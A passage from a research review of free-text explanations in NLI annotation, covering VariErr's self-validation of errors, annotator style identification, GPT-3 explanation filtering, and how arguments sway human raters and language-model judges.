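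Photos did not increase agreement overall, even though they contain details that captions leave out. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85. Annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed. Their confidence averaged 4.67 for written premises that split them three to two, compared with 5.39 for those on which they were unanimous.

To study the reasons, Riedler and colleagues used only the 170 items where disagreement grew, shrank or shifted between labels. These items yielded 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one person.

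| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 234 | 157 |
| **Different label** | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs were too vague to classify. One author sorted all the pairs and a second sorted 101 of them, and their agreement on those 101 had a kappa of 0.74.

Among the people who kept their label and gave clear reasons, 40% changed their reason, a change that the labels alone would not show. One annotator first rejected a hypothesis because the girl in the text was playing and not learning a new program, then rejected it again because her parents were not in the photo.

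The 40% applies only to the 850 pairs, which come from items whose pattern of disagreement changed. Riedler and colleagues left out 27 items where all five annotators moved together from one label to another, and 28 where the votes stayed the same. If everyone kept their label in those 28 items, the share for the whole dataset could be between 30% and 56%, depending on how many changed their reasons.

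The evidence had changed too, so a changed reason here is not a sign of inconsistency. No one judged the same text twice, so we don't know how often people would have given a new reason even if the text had stayed the same.

The 14 cases where the label changed but the reason stayed the same look more like inconsistency. One annotator read a text and chose neutral because the people "could be in Colorado". With the photo, the same annotator chose contradiction because there was no evidence that it was Colorado. Nothing established the location either time, but the annotator treated the lack of evidence first as a reason for neutral and then as a reason for contradiction. The annotator with the hunches also treated a lack of evidence as contradiction.

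### Personal styles and the single gold explanation

Hong and colleagues found that people who had judged the same items had marked preferences for certain kinds of reasons, so it matters whose explanations are used as a standard. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, compared with 16% to 26% for the other three. In VariErr, one annotator relied on absence of mention 44% of the time and another 28%.

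In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such habits are stable enough to identify a person. They trained a program on half of the items to tell which of VariErr's four annotators had written an explanation, then tested it on the other half. Given surface features such as length, punctuation and words like "might", the program was right 50.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

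Much of an explanation's content comes from the item, which all four annotators share. To reduce this influence, Chen and colleagues represented texts as lists of numbers (embeddings) in which similar texts get similar values. Let *q* be the embedding of the premise and hypothesis and *e* the embedding of the label and explanation, both scaled to length 1. They then subtracted the part of *e* that points in the direction of *q*:

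r = e − (e · q) q.

With *r*, the program identified the writer of a single explanation about 57% of the time. When Chen and colleagues averaged *r* over 50 explanations by the same person, the program was right 96.4% of the time, because averaging cancels the features specific to each item and leaves the person's habits.

Chen and colleagues also shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times, and the real annotators differed in their surface features by substantially more, on average, than the shuffled groups did. They found the four annotators of a second dataset, on paraphrases, easier to tell apart. So these people have recognizable habits, but the 96.4% needs qualification. The test groups overlapped heavily, with each explanation appearing in more than 30 of them on average. The embedding included the label, so a preference for neutral helped to identify the annotator,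 and four people are much easier to tell apart than hundreds.

Chen and colleagues describe what they measured as a mixture of how people frame a problem and how they write, so a recognizable style doesn't establish a characteristic way of reasoning. The evidence for stable preferences among reasons comes mainly from the category counts and covers eight people.

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, trained models to predict each VariErr annotator's label and explanation. They report that adding explanations raised the F1 score for label prediction from 70.5 to more than 92. This gain is hard to interpret because learning to explain could not have improved the classifier's predictions. In one version, no training signal passed from the explanation model to the classifier, and in the other, the classifier was frozen. The training prompts for the first version also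 contained the annotators' correct labels.

Sarumi and colleagues' scores for the explanations are more useful. They compared each model's explanations with those of the annotator it was imitating, using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Of their two models, the one that predicted labels better scored 34.1 out of 100 for one annotator and 17.9 for another. Each figure rests on only about 50 test annotations, and they ran no significance tests. Still, the gap suggests that a model's score can depend heavily on who wrote the references.

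A larger test set would not correct for this. Random differences between explanations cancel out over many items, but a writer's habits recur in every reference they wrote. A model that happens to share those habits will consistently score higher than one that gives equally good reasons in another style. The effect could be considerable in e-SNLI, where a few workers seem to have written much of the dataset, but nobody can measure it because the published data do not identify the annotators.

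Similarity to a single reference is also a poor way to detect these habits. Chen and colleagues trained models on one annotator's explanations, then trained them further to prefer those explanations to another annotator's for the same label. After the extra training, an AI judge matched one model's output on VariErr to the right person 32.8% of the time, up from 30.0%, while the output's ROUGE-L similarity to the reference stayed at 0.28 out of 1.

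Several reference explanations per item help if different people write them. Jiang and colleagues found that the variety of words in LiveNLI levelled off after about five explanations per label. This suggests that a handful may be enough, though nobody has shown that the variety of reasons levels off at the same point.

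## VariErr: telling a mistake from a legitimate difference

Jiang and colleagues read the explanations in LiveNLI and judged for themselves which ones contained misreadings. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) left that judgment to the annotators. The researchers showed annotators their own explanations again at least a month later and asked whether the explanations still made sense. They wanted to separate errors from human label variation, in which annotators give one item different labels for valid reasons.

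### Two rounds of annotation

The four annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. In the first round, all four annotated the same 500 NLI items, taken from a set of MultiNLI items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They chose one or more labels per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, or answered "I don't know". This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

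In the second round, the same four people judged all of these pairs, including their own. They saw all the explanations for an item together, without names, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether each one made sense for its label. They did not have to agree with each other, and they made 7,732 judgements in total.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then applied three definitions:

- An explanation is self-validated if its writer answers "yes".
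- It is peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators answer "yes".
- A label is an error if none of the explanations for it is self-validated.

The procedure is time-consuming. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes of work per item.

One premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, which are advertising inserts printed in advance. Its paired hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

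| Label | Explanation | Writer's verdict | Peers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text mentions only how low the price may be | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text does not give the maximum price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5" | No | 2 of 3 |

Neutral remains a valid label, and the other two are errors. The result for contradiction depends on whose judgement counts, because two peers accepted an explanation that its own writer had withdrawn. The writer was right, since the maximum price cannot be inferred from the minimum. A majority vote among the peers would have kept the label.

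### What survived the second round

| | Before judging | Upheld by writers | Upheld by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.57%) | 1,601 (82.82%) |
| Different labels, added up over all items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement on labels (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Many items kept more than one label. In one premise, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that he hurt his head doing so. One annotator chose both entailment, because the picture hit Tommy, and neutral, because the injured person might be someone else. That annotator stood by both explanations, and two of the three peers accepted each of them. The word "his" allows both readings, so more careful annotation would not have reduced this item to a single label.

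Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators identified their own errors in 188 items (37.6%). The rule for labels cannot produce this figure. Only 129 labels (878 minus 749) lost all support from their writers, so at most 129 items (25.8%) can contain an error in that sense. The reported figure probably counts every item in which at least one annotator did not uphold an explanation they had written. *On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference* (Peng, 2025) uses this looser kind of definition, counting any first-round annotation that its own writer invalidates as an error.

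The rise in agreement is partly a product of the method. Weber-Genzel and colleagues calculated the later values after removing the rejected pairs, many of which had labels that few annotators had chosen. Removing minority labels raises agreement even if those labels were defensible. The effect is strongest for peer validation, which removes whatever most of the other annotators reject. The increase from 0.35 to 0.69 therefore doesn't show that the four annotators came to interpret the sentences the same way.

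### Why neutral labels were hard to reject

Writers rejected 16% of their own explanations for entailment and 18% for contradiction, but only 6% for neutral. Their peers also rejected most of the entailment and contradiction explanations that the writers rejected. Writers and peers rarely rejected the same neutral explanations. The published counts imply that peers alone rejected 92 neutral explanations, writers alone rejected 35, and both rejected 26.

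This is probably because a neutral explanation only has to name something the premise leaves open, and that is still open in the second round a month later. To withdraw the label, the writer has to decide that the gap is too small to matter. People can keep disagreeing about that even if no one has misread anything.

One item shows how close such decisions can be. The premise is that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted by it. Two annotators chose neutral because the students might not be delighted. One of them later rejected their own explanation, although two peers accepted it. The other stood by a similar explanation that two peers rejected, and only that kept the neutral label from being counted as an error.

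### Second thoughts and other people's reasons

The annotator who withdrew the neutral explanation also accepted another annotator's argument for entailment, that "savor" implies delight. That argument may have revealed a real mistake or just been persuasive at the time. The design cannot separate these possibilities, because every annotator saw the competing explanations before judging their own.

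*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) offers some evidence that people give too much credit to existing judgements. Raters reviewed lists of translation errors to which the researchers had added false ones, in places that no earlier rater had marked. The raters deleted or changed most of the false errors but kept more than the researchers had expected. Re-annotation also increased agreement. This increase is better evidence of quality than the one in VariErr, because the researchers compared two groups with no members in common, whereas in VariErr the same four people wrote the explanations, read them all and judged them.

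Leaving out the names may not have made the judging anonymous either. Chen and colleagues' program could often identify who wrote a VariErr explanation. They found that one annotator wrote the longest explanations on average and another used the most words such as "might". A person could notice such habits too, and would probably recognise their own sentences most easily.

People also change their minds without being influenced. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart. For NLI, the workers repeated their own label 72.6% of the time, while two different workers agreed 58.6% of the time. The items were deliberately chosen for their history of disagreement, so self-agreement on ordinary items is probably higher. Researchers seldom check this. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers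 in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how consistent individual annotators were.

A rate of 72.6% need not mean that the workers were careless. Suppose someone finds two labels possible, leans towards one of them by about five to one, and decides afresh each time. The chance of giving the same label twice is then

0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify such cases by combining agreement between people with each person's own consistency. Disagreement between people who each stayed consistent would indicate a subjective item. If they also contradicted themselves, that would indicate an ambiguous item or poor work. When this idea was tested, experts' judgements of which items were subjective or ambiguous did not match the pattern of agreement.

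VariErr's 88.57% is much higher than 72.6%, but it measures something easier. The annotators only had to find their old explanation acceptable, not label the items again from scratch, so they could accept it even if they now preferred a different label. Unlike the crowdworkers, they were also trained.

People often improve their answers when they revise them. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed people earlier answers and let them revise, without any new information. Average accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions rose from 83% to 88%, and people also got better at guessing the star ratings of film reviews. This supports giving the later judgement more weight, although NLI has no answer key to check it against. Greater agreement between annotators after a second look is, on its own, weaker evidence that their later judgements are better.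 In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time, and their new scores were closer to each other's than to their own first scores. Many of those texts were chosen because the first scores had been far apart, so some convergence was to be expected.

### A wrong label or a badly written reason?

The judges decided whether an explanation made sense for its label, so a "no" can mean either that the label is wrong or that the label is fine but the explanation doesn't support it.

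Both problems occur in an item about Jesuits in Asia. The premise is that "they" made little effort to convert the local people, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator chose entailment and wrote that both sentences suggest "that the speaker does not understand". This explanation is unrelated to the item and may have been meant for another one. The same annotator also chose contradiction and explained it sensibly. All four judges rejected the entailment explanation, and the entailment label was also wrong.

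Another annotator explained the contradiction with "They did not try to expand their territory". All three peers accepted this explanation, but the annotator later answered "I don't know" when judging it, which counts as a failure to self-validate. The label still counted as valid because the other three annotators had also explained it and stood by their explanations. If this annotator had been the only one to choose contradiction, a correct label would have been counted as an error because one person doubted one sentence.

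So whether a label counts as an error depends heavily on how many people chose it. Writers failed to uphold 11.4% of all explanations. If that risk were the same for every explanation and independent of the others, a label with one explanation would be counted as an error 11.4% of the time, and a label with two only 0.114², or 1.3%, of the time. This rule would make rare labels look worse even if they were wrong no more often than common ones, though they may well be wrong more often.

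Writers did not uphold 221 explanations. Each of the 129 labels counted as errors had at least one of these explanations, so at most 92 of them can belong to labels that were kept. In most cases the label was rejected along with the explanation, and nobody knows how many of those labels would have been kept with a better explanation. Asking the judges separately whether the label could be right and whether the explanation supports it would have shown the difference.

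### Separating the sources of disagreement

The rule gives a yes-or-no answer for each label and treats all four writers alike. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the same data with methods from survey research and psychological testing, where an observed answer is a true value plus several kinds of error. They describe an annotator's tendency to give the correct label as

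Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μⱼ represents the true label of item *j*, βⱼ how difficult the item is for everyone, ρᵢ the stable habits of annotator *i*, and σᵢⱼₜ whatever varies from one occasion *t* to the next, such as tiredness. A logistic function converts the total into a probability. To allow for legitimate differences, Chew and colleagues replace the shared truth μⱼ with a personal one, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is a lasting difference in how annotator *i* understands item *j*.

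They estimated these components in three ways. For the first, they treated the label with the most "yes" judgements as correct and counted departures from it as errors. Items then differed more than annotators did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale. For the second, an error was an explanation that its own writer later rejected. Now the annotators differed enormously (1.19) and the items hardly at all (0.05). The third model predicted whether a given judge would accept a given writer's explanation:

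| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Particular pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Writer | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe VariErr better than a shared one, but their own test does not clearly support this. Under that test, the variances of writers and pairings should be far larger than that of items, but they are far smaller. The 16 pairings also include the four in which people judged their own work, so a general tendency to favour one's own work would count as a special understanding between writer and judge.

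The largest component is how strict the judges were. According to the model, a judge of average strictness accepts about 91% of explanations, a judge one standard deviation stricter accepts 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient accepts 97%. Judges accepted the different writers' explanations at nearly the same rate. Together with the second model, this suggests that some people rejected more of their own explanations mainly because they were stricter, not because they had written worse ones. A label that only a strict annotator chose is therefore more likely to be classed as an "error" than the same label from a lenient one. The yes-or-no rule doesn't account for this, but the statistical model could be used to correct for it. With only four annotators, though, all estimates of how much people differ are rough.

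Two other results deserve caution. Chew and colleagues estimated variation between occasions by scoring each annotation with and without regard to the explanation and treating the two scores as separate trials, not by having the labelling repeated. They also report that the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items, but they called an item ambiguous if judges had accepted more than one label for it. The same judgements determined which label was correct, so the two measures were bound to be related.

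### Finding the errors automatically

If a program could find such errors, researchers would not need a second round. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this by having programs rank all 878 labels from most to least likely to be errors. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is high when the real errors come near the top. A random order scores 14.7 out of 100.

| Basis of the ranking | Average precision |
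|---|---|
| Small model's doubts about a label during training | 22.8 |
| GPT-4's ratings of the human explanations (2024) | 31.3 |
| Votes for the label from 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 |
| Number of VariErr annotators who chose the label | 40.8 |
| Number of "yes" judgements from peers | 46.5 |
| Number of VariErr annotators, with ties broken by the small model | 50.4 |

GPT-4 was the best of the programs in 2024, but counting how many of the four annotators had chosen a label worked better. That is less surprising because the rule favours popular labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also infer from the table that a few trained annotators detect errors better than a large crowd. However, the peers had read the explanations that the writers were reconsidering, while the crowdworkers had only chosen labels.

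*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) removed the need for human explanations by having four open models write and then rate explanations for each possible label. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached an average precision of 26.8, and only when it saw all four models' explanations side by side. The comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair, because GPT-4 rated the explanations that the annotators had written. If a model writes a good explanation for a label, rating that explanation will not reveal that the annotator's was bad.

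Self-checking may itself be a weakness of language models. Tao and colleagues found that the models, unlike people, gained almost nothing from reconsidering their answers to the mathematics questions. All five main models got worse at guessing film ratings when they reconsidered their guesses. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern.

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the errors makes the data more useful. They trained small models on VariErr's labels to predict how 100 crowdworkers had divided their votes on other items. Removing the labels that their own human writers had later rejected made the predictions worse. For BERT, the divergence from the crowd's votes rose from 0.170 to 0.251, where 0 would be a perfect match. A good filter could have this effect, because the crowd's votes contain mistakes too. We would also expect this result if the rule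 removes labels that a fair number of people would defend. Removing the labels that the language models had flagged improved predictions of the most popular label but usually not the match with the full distribution of votes.

The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4 or Llama-3.3-70B and would probably do better, but perhaps not on every kind of error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 on four other annotation tasks. GPT-5 made fewer model-specific errors, but errors from task ambiguity changed by less than 1% on each task. A strong model should easily spot an explanation that belongs to a different item, like the one about the speaker who does not understand. Predicting that a particular annotator would give up on "savor" is much harder, because it depends on that person's strictness as well as on the text.

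## GPT-3 against the crowd: asking people which explanation is better

The VariErr annotators judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) instead asked workers to choose the better of two explanations for the same item, usually one from an existing dataset and one from the language model GPT-3. The scores are mostly of historical interest because GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the study also tested a form of quality control that researchers still use, in which people vote on generated explanations and a program learns from the votes.

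### Prompts and votes

GPT-3 had no special training in explaining labels. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples of items with their gold labels and explanations. The prompt ended with a new item, its gold label and the word "why?", and GPT-3 then wrote an explanation. For a premise about a dog carrying an object in the snow and the hypothesis that the dog is asleep in its dog house, it wrote "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

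Wiegreffe and colleagues first took the worked examples in their prompts from CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI, then replaced the explanations with their own. Workers preferred the output from the new prompts by 80% to 7% for CoS-E, 75% to 16% for ECQA and 42% to 31% for e-SNLI. But even careful writers had trouble defending labels they had not chosen. In one of the new examples, the premise is that there is a red truck behind the horses, the hypothesis is that the horses are becoming suspicious of the speaker's apples, and the gold label is contradiction. The researchers wrote that the truck "does not imply there are apples", which is a reason to label the pair neutral.

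Three Mechanical Turk workers then voted on each of 250 pairs per dataset. The votes missing from the table were ties.

| Share of votes | CoS-E | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the dataset's explanations | GPT-3 44.8%, crowd 20.3% | GPT-3 34.4%, crowd 52.7% | GPT-3 24.8%, crowd 63.6% |
| Prompts with the researchers' explanations | GPT-3 78.9%, crowd 7.2% | GPT-3 45.7%, crowd 44.5% | GPT-3 40.7%, crowd 49.6% |
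| The same, after filtering | GPT-3 93.5%, crowd 2.9% | GPT-3 70.1%, crowd 19.9% | GPT-3 43.2%, crowd 49.9% |

The result for CoS-E is unsurprising, since the raters in *WT5?!* had accepted only 16% of its explanations. When the prompts contained CoS-E explanations, GPT-3 even reproduced the sentence about rivers and valleys.

Wiegreffe and colleagues report that, with the better prompts, workers judged GPT-3's explanation at least as good as the human one more than half the time in all three datasets. For e-SNLI the figure is 50.4%, including ties. Workers could declare a tie when both explanations were equally good or equally bad, so an explanation judged at least as good as the human one could still be bad.

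The comparison with ECQA was also somewhat unfair. ECQA's writers had to refute every wrong option, but the workers saw only the question and the correct answer, so the refutations would probably have looked like padding to them. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the other options because they had found it hard to judge an explanation when they thought a different option was right. They acknowledge that this may have put ECQA at a slight disadvantage.

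### What the workers valued

Other workers rated explanations one at a time. They first judged whether an explanation was true and grammatical without seeing its item. They then saw the item and judged whether the explanation added new information and whether that information supported the answer. In a separate round, workers judged whether the explanation was acceptable overall. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

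| | GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3 on SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grammatical | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Adds information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Supports the label | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Acceptable | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-3 wrote grammatical, true sentences that often added little new information. ECQA's explanations added more and supported the answer better, but crowdworkers rated them acceptable less often. Across all ratings, acceptability correlated most strongly with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with new information (0.05). CoS-E's ungrammatical sentences probably account for some of the correlation with grammar.

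Workers judging one explanation at a time accepted e-SNLI's explanations far more often than GPT-3's, although the side-by-side votes were fairly close. On the scale used for these single judgements, an average of 0.7 means that about 85% were "yes", and 0 means that half were.

Agreement between workers was modest. For the side-by-side votes on unfiltered explanations, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. When workers judged whether e-SNLI's explanations added information, alpha was −0.14, which is worse than chance. About 60% of those answers were "yes", so a lopsided distribution cannot explain the low agreement. Averages over 250 items may still reveal real differences between datasets, but we can learn very little about a single explanation from its rating for new information.

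### Generate five, keep one

Up to this point, GPT-3 had produced one explanation per item by always choosing the most probable next word. All three workers accepted this explanation for 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA items and 31.5% of the SNLI items. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried to improve on that in three steps:

1. GPT-3 generates four more explanations per item, with some randomness in the choice of words.
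2. Three workers answer "yes" or "no" to whether each explanation is acceptable.
3. A smaller language model trains on these votes and learns to predict which explanations people will accept. For a new item, it picks the most promising of the five.

Voting is much easier than writing. Workers needed less than 40 seconds for five explanations and earned 20 cents.

| Chosen explanation accepted by all three workers | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
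|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Choice of the text GPT-3 found most probable | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter given only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The full filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities, but a filter that received neither the question nor the label achieved more than half of the full filter's improvement over random choice. Evidently, much of what workers reward can be seen in the explanation alone, such as whether it is true and well written.

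The "best possible" row is probably too optimistic. Suppose each of three workers has a 63% chance of accepting an explanation. All three then accept it about a quarter of the time (0.63³ ≈ 0.25), and at least one of four such explanations passes this unanimous vote 68% of the time, even if none is better than the others.

When the filter replaced GPT-3's first explanation, ratings for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 for CommonsenseQA and from 0.0 to 0.5 for SNLI, while ratings for grammar fell slightly. Unanimous approval still didn't guarantee a good explanation. In one SNLI item, the premise is that an officer stands to the left of a large structure, and the hypothesis is that an officer enjoys coffee in a shop. The filter picked an explanation that says the officer is *in* the structure, which "is not the same as enjoying coffee in a shop". All three workers accepted it, although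 it misstates the premise and doesn't explain why the two scenes conflict.

Wiegreffe and colleagues knew that acceptability is subjective. Agreement between workers (alpha) on the test explanations was 0.40 for CommonsenseQA and 0.50 for SNLI, though a footnote gives 0.39 for SNLI. The three workers split on 44% of the CommonsenseQA explanations and 31% of the SNLI ones. To address this, the researchers told workers to treat the gold label as correct, counted a test explanation as acceptable only if all three workers approved it, and had a new group judge the SNLI test explanations again. The filter's score fell only from 38.7% to 35.0% with the new group's judgments, so it had not merely learned the first group's preferences.

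The researchers also gave applicants an exam. The first 17 applicants matched the researchers' answers on 5 to 14 of 18 questions. The researchers read these applicants' answers and decided by hand who qualified, then required later applicants to score at least 11, the first group's median. During the study, they replaced the work of anyone whose removal substantially raised alpha. Both steps exclude careless workers, but also careful ones with different standards, so the remaining workers' agreement overstates how much people in general would agree.

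### What judging and editing can catch

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that a second group of workers check the explanations that a first group writes. In the simpler version, Collect-And-Judge, the second group rates the explanations and the researchers discard the bad ones. In Collect-And-Edit, the second group rewrites the explanations. The GPT-3 pipeline is a form of Collect-And-Judge with a language model in place of the writers.

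Judges can catch explanations that are false, garbled or irrelevant, and would surely have rejected the rivers sentence in CoS-E. They cannot add a missing step, and may not notice the gap if they fill it in mentally. Requiring a majority or unanimous vote also favours familiar reasons, so a good but unusual explanation may be rejected. If judges must assume that the gold label is right, they cannot catch a wrong label.

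An editor can add the missing step or correct a false statement. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite an experiment in which workers edited NLI hypotheses instead of writing new ones, and the resulting data contained fewer of the patterns that models use as shortcuts. They expect similar benefits for explanations but did not test this. However, an edited explanation may combine two people's reasons. It no longer records why the first person chose the label, and the explanations in LiveNLI are valuable because they record this.

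Neither judges nor editors can tell whether a model's explanation is faithful. When Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 predict the labels, it was right on only 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA items and 46% of the SNLI items. Yet workers found its explanations of the gold labels about as acceptable on the items it got wrong as on those it got right. On SNLI, the average acceptability rating was slightly higher for the items it got wrong (0.1 compared with −0.1).

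### Does an explanation help anyone?

People may like an explanation without learning anything from it. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how explanations affect readers' answers. Five workers answered each question, read an explanation from a language model and answered again, and the majority answer counted each time. The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps, and OpenBookQA, which covers school science. Joshi and colleagues avoided NLI and CommonsenseQA because people already do better than models on those tasks and so have little to learn from an explanation.

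| Answers before and after reading | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right ("useful") | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right both times ("unsure") | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after reading ("not useful") | 35.0% | 54.9% |

We can't tell from these categories whether the explanations helped on balance, because the last one combines readers who stayed wrong with readers who were right until they read the explanation. If the second group accounted for more than 17.8% of the StrategyQA cases, the explanations did more harm than good.

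A "useful" explanation need not be a good one either, because anyone who starts with the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question and switches becomes right. For example, one question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model explained that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement belongs to the early 20th century, but the explanation counts as useful because readers changed their answer to "yes", which is correct.

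T5-Large was the most accurate model, answering 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly compared with GPT-3's 60%, but GPT-3's explanations were useful more often (20.3% of cases, compared with 15.1%). How similar an explanation was to the human ones was almost unrelated to how useful it was.

Joshi and colleagues also had workers check the StrategyQA explanations for eight qualities, including grammar, truth, conciseness, new information and whether the explanation leaked the answer. The detailed results offer little support for the abstract's claim that conciseness and novelty are associated with usefulness. According to their statistical model, an explanation has about a 37% chance of helping if it is concise and 33% if it isn't. The chance is 33% if it contains new information and 37% if it doesn't. The most helpful pair of qualities was correct grammar and a leaked answer, but the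 estimated effect of every pair they list is smaller than its margin of uncertainty. Agreement about the qualities was also low, with an average alpha between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the source of the explanations.

So the study does not identify a quality that a dataset maker could require to get helpful explanations. Its design is more valuable than its list of qualities, because the readers' first answers show what they believed before the explanation could influence them.

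### Ratings made after reading an argument

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this influence directly in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations, and selected the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of these answers. For example, one question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer is "bedroom", and GPT-4o argued against it by saying that many households treat a bedroom as a shared space.

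Five people rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. Palta and colleagues compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments.

| People's average rating | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, correct answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
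| Social IQA, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and correct answers less plausible, shrinking the gap between them by 42% for Social IQA and 46% for CommonsenseQA. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. Another possibility is that the new raters used the middle of the scale more than the earlier ones did. Asking a new group to rate the answers without arguments would have settled this. For Social IQA, the shift caused by supporting arguments also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

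Comparing arguments for an answer with arguments against it avoids the problem, because both sets of ratings are new. Whether an argument was for or against the answer changed the average rating by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The raters needed no help with these commonsense questions.

Unlike with people, supporting arguments also raised the 17 language models' ratings of correct answers, by 0.25 to 0.42 points. They raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points.

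Anyone who reads an explanation and then rates how well it supports the label is therefore no longer an independent judge of the label, because the explanation may have changed their view of it. The same applies to the second round of VariErr, in which annotators read everyone's arguments before judging their own. Researchers can limit the problem by recording the rater's own answer first, as Joshi and colleagues did, and by including explanations of wrong labels to see how often raters accept them. Telling raters to assume that the label is correct, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, settles disputes about the label but leaves raters no reason to resist a bad argument for it.

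### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge explanations, but the models are easily swayed too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. Adding an ordinary explanation reduced the share of wrong answers the models rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%.

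To find out whether the models were judging worse or just more leniently, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W and R are the rejection rates for wrong and right answers, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The value d′ measures how well a judge separates wrong answers from right ones, while a lower c means that the judge accepts more answers of both kinds. On average, c fell by 0.39 and d′ barely changed, so the explanations made the judges more lenient but not more discerning. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. Empty, generic explanations did not have this effect, and explanations taken from other items made the judges stricter.

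Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a separate dataset. The weakness is therefore common but not universal. The tests used images, so the size of the effect may differ for text.

*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of free-text explanations. Thirteen fine-tuned models explained their labels for NLI, fact-checking and detecting errors in summaries. Three workers rated each of 1,560 explanations on whether it justified the label. One of the automatic scores came from the largest version of the acceptability filter that Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained on votes about GPT-3's explanations.

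| Automatic score | Strength of rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Acceptability filter | 0.48 |
| Themis | 0.39 |
| TigerScore | 0.22 |
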